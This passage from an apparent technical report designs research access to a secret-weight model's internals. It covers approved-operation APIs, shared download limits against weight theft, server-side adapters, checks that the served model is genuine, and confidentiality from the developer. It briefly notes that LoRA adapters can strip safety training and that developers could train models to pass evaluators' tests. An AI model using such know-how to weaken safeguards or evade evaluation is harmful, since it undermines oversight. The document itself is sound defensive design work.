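nnterp keeps the original names available alongside the standard ones, so the laboratory would have to block the original names. It would also have to edit error messages, because PyTorch's usual message about mismatched shapes includes both shapes. Unless the map included shapes, researchers could no longer check them on their own computers, so the server would have to check them before each run.

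Outsiders would also need evidence that the names on the map are accurate. When nnterp loads a model, it tests whether outputs have the expected shapes, whether attention probabilities add up to one and whether an intervention changes the output. When an update to the Hugging Face library changed what Qwen and Llama layers return, these tests detected it on the first day. A laboratory could run similar tests and publish the results.

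Even a simplified map of the model shows how many layers it has, and any saved activation shows the length of its vector. The laboratory could hide both by naming positions only by their approximate depth and keeping all vectors on the server under labels. A researcher could then ask the server to subtract one labelled vector from another and add the result halfway through the model. This would be enough for steering and basic patching, but not for tracing a mechanism through individual attention heads.

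It might be simpler to tell approved researchers the layer count and vector length under a non-disclosure agreement. Users can sometimes work out the vector length from log-probabilities alone, so a laboratory that provides them may gain little by hiding the length elsewhere.

### Approved operations or general code

NDIF has moved from running a recorded list of operations to running Python code. The older design is safer for secret weights because a laboratory can check every operation on a fixed list in advance.

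*OrigaMI* shows how such a list might work in a fast serving engine. Its users write short programs that specify which layers and which part of them to target, whether to read or change the value there, and under what condition. The calculations come from a library of 15 routines, and developers can add their own. Blum, Silberstein and David, who built the system at the Technion in Israel, surveyed 20 published methods and found that eight attachment points within a layer were enough for all of them.

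The program for conditional steering, which makes the model refuse only when an activation meets a condition, is eight lines long. The system checks each program before running it and rejects any that uses an unregistered routine or a part of the model that the operator hasn't exposed. It also rejects any condition that depends on the layer being changed or a later one, which is a narrow version of nnsight's rule against cycles.

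These checks would suit a service for outsiders, but OrigaMI is meant to run finished methods in production. Its programs can read and write activations but can't request gradients, so they don't support attribution patching. The operator compiles them before the service starts, so a researcher who wanted a new operation would probably have to wait for the laboratory to approve it and rebuild the service. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that OrigaMI doesn't strictly separate the memory of different programs or fully check custom routines, so a laboratory that used it would have to write or review every routine itself.

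According to the package page for vLLM Lens, *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*, adding a new type of hook requires editing the tool's source code. This is inconvenient for researchers on their own machines, but it would be a safeguard for a laboratory, since only people who can change the server's software could add new types.

The operations a laboratory lets outsiders run could include reading, replacing, adding and averaging vectors, comparing output scores, and taking gradients at chosen activations. That list would cover the logit lens, probes, both kinds of patching, and steering. It would still fall short of what Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can indirectly run any process on the model without copying its parameters. The difference matters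 most for new methods, which may need operations nobody had thought of when the list was written.

### How much data may leave

In his 2024 memo, Bau proposes strict limits on outgoing data for closed models. Copying the weights would then take the combined bandwidth of all users for many months or years, and an attentive operator would notice. He argues that researchers could accept such limits because nnsight lets them do their calculations on the server and download very little. The memo doesn't suggest a specific limit.

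A model the size of Llama-3.1-70B has 70.6 billion weights, which take up about 141 GB at two bytes each. One token's activations at one layer take up 16,384 bytes, so one layer's activations for about 8.6 million tokens take up as much space as all the weights.

Suppose that 100 researchers use the service and the laboratory wants their combined downloads to take two years to reach 141 GB. Each researcher could then download about 59 MB a month:

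141 GB / (100 researchers × 24 months) ≈ 59 MB

| Experiment | Data returned | Within 59 MB? |
|---|---|---|
| Patching at 80 layers and 40 positions, for 1,000 pairs of prompts | 3.2 million scores, 12.8 MB | Yes |
| Last-token vectors at one layer, for a probe trained on 3,000 statements | 49 MB | Yes, but little remains for other work |
| The same vectors for 25,000 statements | 410 MB | No |
| One layer's activations for 100 million tokens, to train a sparse autoencoder | 1.6 TB | No |

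A researcher could therefore repeat a large patching study four times a month, but would need more than 2,000 years to download the autoencoder's training data. That data would take up almost 12 times as much space as the model's weights.

The laboratory would have to let researchers train sparse autoencoders on its server. An autoencoder with eight features for every number in the model's vectors would take up about 2.1 GB, so it would have to stay on the server too. Researchers could still use it there, because a list of the features that a prompt activates typically takes up only a few bytes per request, according to *OrigaMI*.

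The limit has to apply to all users together. If the laboratory allowed each of the 100 researchers 1 GB a month, their combined downloads would reach 141 GB in about six weeks. The limit can be higher for larger models. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 TB, so the same two-year rule would allow each researcher 833 MB a month. A limit on volume does not prove that no information about the weights leaks, because even small results depend on them.

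Hurel and colleagues recommend further controls against theft, including logs of each session, interfaces that offer only what each evaluation needs, and "no-export environments". A laboratory could combine these with Bau's limit, for instance by letting researchers view plots of activations on the server but download only scores.

### Adapters trained on the server

A limit on outgoing data wouldn't stop users from downloading a small adapter. The LoRA adapter in the sample code from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues takes up only 131 KB at two bytes per weight.

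A laboratory might still object to releasing a trained adapter because its dimensions reveal the length of the model's vectors and its values come from gradients of the secret model. An adapter can also weaken safety training, as LoRA training did to Llama 2-Chat 70B in research cited by Hurel and colleagues. They recommend "sandboxed fine-tuning" to protect against this kind of misuse, but this doesn't settle whether the trained adapter may leave the sandbox.

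A cautious laboratory would keep the adapter on the server, attach it only to requests from the researcher who created it, and delete it when the project ends. The researcher would lose little during the project, because an adapter is of little use without its model. But they couldn't publish it with their results, and nobody else could repeat the work unless the laboratory kept the adapter and gave them access.

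Probes are a simpler case if the laboratory already lets researchers download some activations. Researchers can use those activations to train a probe on their own computers, so there is little reason to stop them from downloading one trained on the server from the same data.

### Adding access to software built for speed

A laboratory has to optimise its serving software to respond quickly to many customers, and those optimisations can interfere with experiments. Users of standard vLLM need a plug-in, such as the one *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) presents, to access important internal states. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* describes earlier interpretability methods as largely incompatible with realistic multi-GPU serving of models with more than ten billion weights.

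Part of the problem is that fast engines record the sequence of GPU steps once, as a CUDA graph, and then replay it without involving the CPU. If a researcher's Python code has to run between two steps, the engine can't replay the whole sequence and has to start each step separately.

Blum and colleagues compared their own system, OrigaMI, with NNsight and TransformerLens by steering one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The average time between tokens rose by 154% with NNsight, 443% with TransformerLens, and 1.2% with OrigaMI, which builds its operations into the recording. NNsight's speed varied greatly between versions in the vLLM Lens tests, so 154% isn't a fixed overhead for flexibility.

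OrigaMI reduced the number of tokens processed per second by an average of 1.84% across nine methods and four models. The operator can switch each method on or off for individual requests, and a method switched off for the whole service adds no measurable delay. A laboratory could therefore prepare several methods in advance without slowing the service for ordinary customers.

Sparse autoencoders add more overhead. One autoencoder increased the average time between tokens by 2.6–9.1%, depending on the model, and autoencoders on five layers increased it by 13.5–42.8%. They also use memory that the engine would otherwise use for customers' conversations. In a test with Llama-3.1-70B on four GPUs, the autoencoders used 11.5 GB on each GPU. When Blum and colleagues switched them off and released the memory, the engine could handle about 50 requests at once instead of 35.

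Collecting attention probabilities also slows text generation less than before. OrigaMI modifies Flash Attention to keep only the probabilities above a chosen threshold. Since each token's probabilities add up to one, a threshold of 0.01 leaves at most 100 per token, however long the text is. The modified version increased the average time between tokens by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% when the system calculated the probabilities a second time.

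Small differences in how an engine stores its data also take work to handle. *VERS* (2026) describes steering a model inside vLLM, which keeps a layer's output in two tensors. The steering code has to edit their sum, which is the vector researchers usually want to change. In models that divide a layer's work among several "expert" networks, the code has to wait until the engine has combined their outputs. *VERS* reports checks that its changes happened at the right tokens. An outsider who can't see the engine's code would depend on the laboratory to run such checks.

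Most of this evidence comes from vLLM, and a laboratory with its own engine would have to repeat the work. It could avoid this by loading a second copy of the model in ordinary PyTorch just for research. The copy would be slower and need its own GPUs, but experiments would no longer affect customers.

### A version for the laboratory's own staff

These restrictions are unnecessary for employees who are already allowed to copy the weights, as Anthropic's interpretability team was when it used Garçon. But a laboratory may want most of its researchers to work without holding the weights, in case someone steals an employee's login or an employee is dishonest. Hurel and colleagues mention a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged in 2025 with stealing information about the company's AI supercomputers.

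A version for staff could allow much more than one for outsiders. Employees could write general Python if the code ran in a separate process that received activations but had no access to the weights. Copying activations between processes would slow some experiments. The platform could save activations in bulk to the company's own storage, where a team could use them to train a sparse autoencoder.

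The staff column in the table below is an inference throughout. The last column shows where the restrictions on outsiders come from.

| Part of the design | Laboratory staff | Outsiders | Basis for the outsider version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Blocked unless a project needs them | Blocked | Published proposals |
| Map of the model | Complete | Standard names only | Inference from nnterp |
| User code | General Python, separate from the weights | Approved operations | Published designs, mostly for other purposes |
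| Returned data | Bulk activations in company storage | Small results, with a limit for all users together | Published proposal; the 59 MB figure is an illustration |
| Trained adapters | Company storage | Kept on the server | Inference |

### What outsiders would need to know about the model

The laboratory would also have to keep old versions of its models available to outside researchers. Charnock and colleagues argue that independent replication depends on continued access to the same model after the developer has replaced it. Continued access probably matters even more for work on internals than for tests of behaviour, because a steering vector or sparse autoencoder made for one version may not work on the next, even if both versions give similar answers.

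Each version of the model would need a permanent name that identifies its weights, their precision, the tokenizer and the map of modules. Storing another 141 GB version costs little. The laboratory wouldn't have to keep every old version on GPUs if it could load one on request, as NDIF does.

An outsider would also want proof that the model on the research service is the one the public uses. A simple check is to send the same prompts to both services and compare the answers. In principle, access to internals needn't change the answers. With no steering active, OrigaMI's answers matched those of ordinary vLLM token for token. But *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* points out that commercial services don't always provide output probabilities, and that the methods they use to calculate these probabilities are neither transparent nor deterministic. The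 comparison could reveal an accidental mix-up, such as an old checkpoint on the research service. It would be much weaker evidence against deliberate substitution, because a slightly retrained model might answer most of the prompts the same way.

For stronger evidence, the laboratory could publish a hash of the weights, which is a short code calculated from the weight file. If any weight changes, so does the hash. Outsiders couldn't calculate the hash without the weights, but an auditor inside the laboratory could check that both services had loaded files with the same hash.

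A secure enclave might do this without an auditor. It is an isolated part of a processor, designed to keep data secret even from the machine's operator, and it can issue a signed statement about the software it has loaded. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. Charnock and colleagues think both could support deeper access, but that both probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before developers can rely on them widely. Secure enclaves, for example, still require all parties to be online at the same time.

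### Keeping experiments confidential from the developer

A laboratory running its own platform could see users' prompts and code, as NDIF's operator can, but it would also be the company under examination. If it saw an evaluator's tests, it could train its next model to pass them, or prepare a response before the evaluator had finished.

Bau suggests that neutral organisations could host models, mainly so that companies adapting a model don't have to show their training data to a developer who might compete with them. This arrangement would also help evaluators, but the developer would have to put its secret weights on somebody else's machines. An enclave could in principle protect both sides by decrypting the experiment only where the developer can't read it.

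However, confidential experiments conflict with the developer's own security measures. Hurel and colleagues want developers to review session logs and query patterns for signs of theft, which they can't fully do if the experiments are secret. The developer could instead record only the amount of data returned and the types of operation used. This would be enough to enforce Bau's limit but might miss a subtler attack.

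If someone has to read the experiments, a "clean team" could do it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines this as a group with access to confidential information but no part in its organisation's competitive decisions. Such a team could review requests without showing them to the people who train the models.

Tlaie and Farrell preferred evaluations at the developer's premises but considered them infeasible in 2025. By autumn 2026, METR and Goodfire had agreed to work inside the companies. On-site evaluators can more easily check which model they are testing, but if they use the company's computers, they still have to trust the company not to read their experiments.
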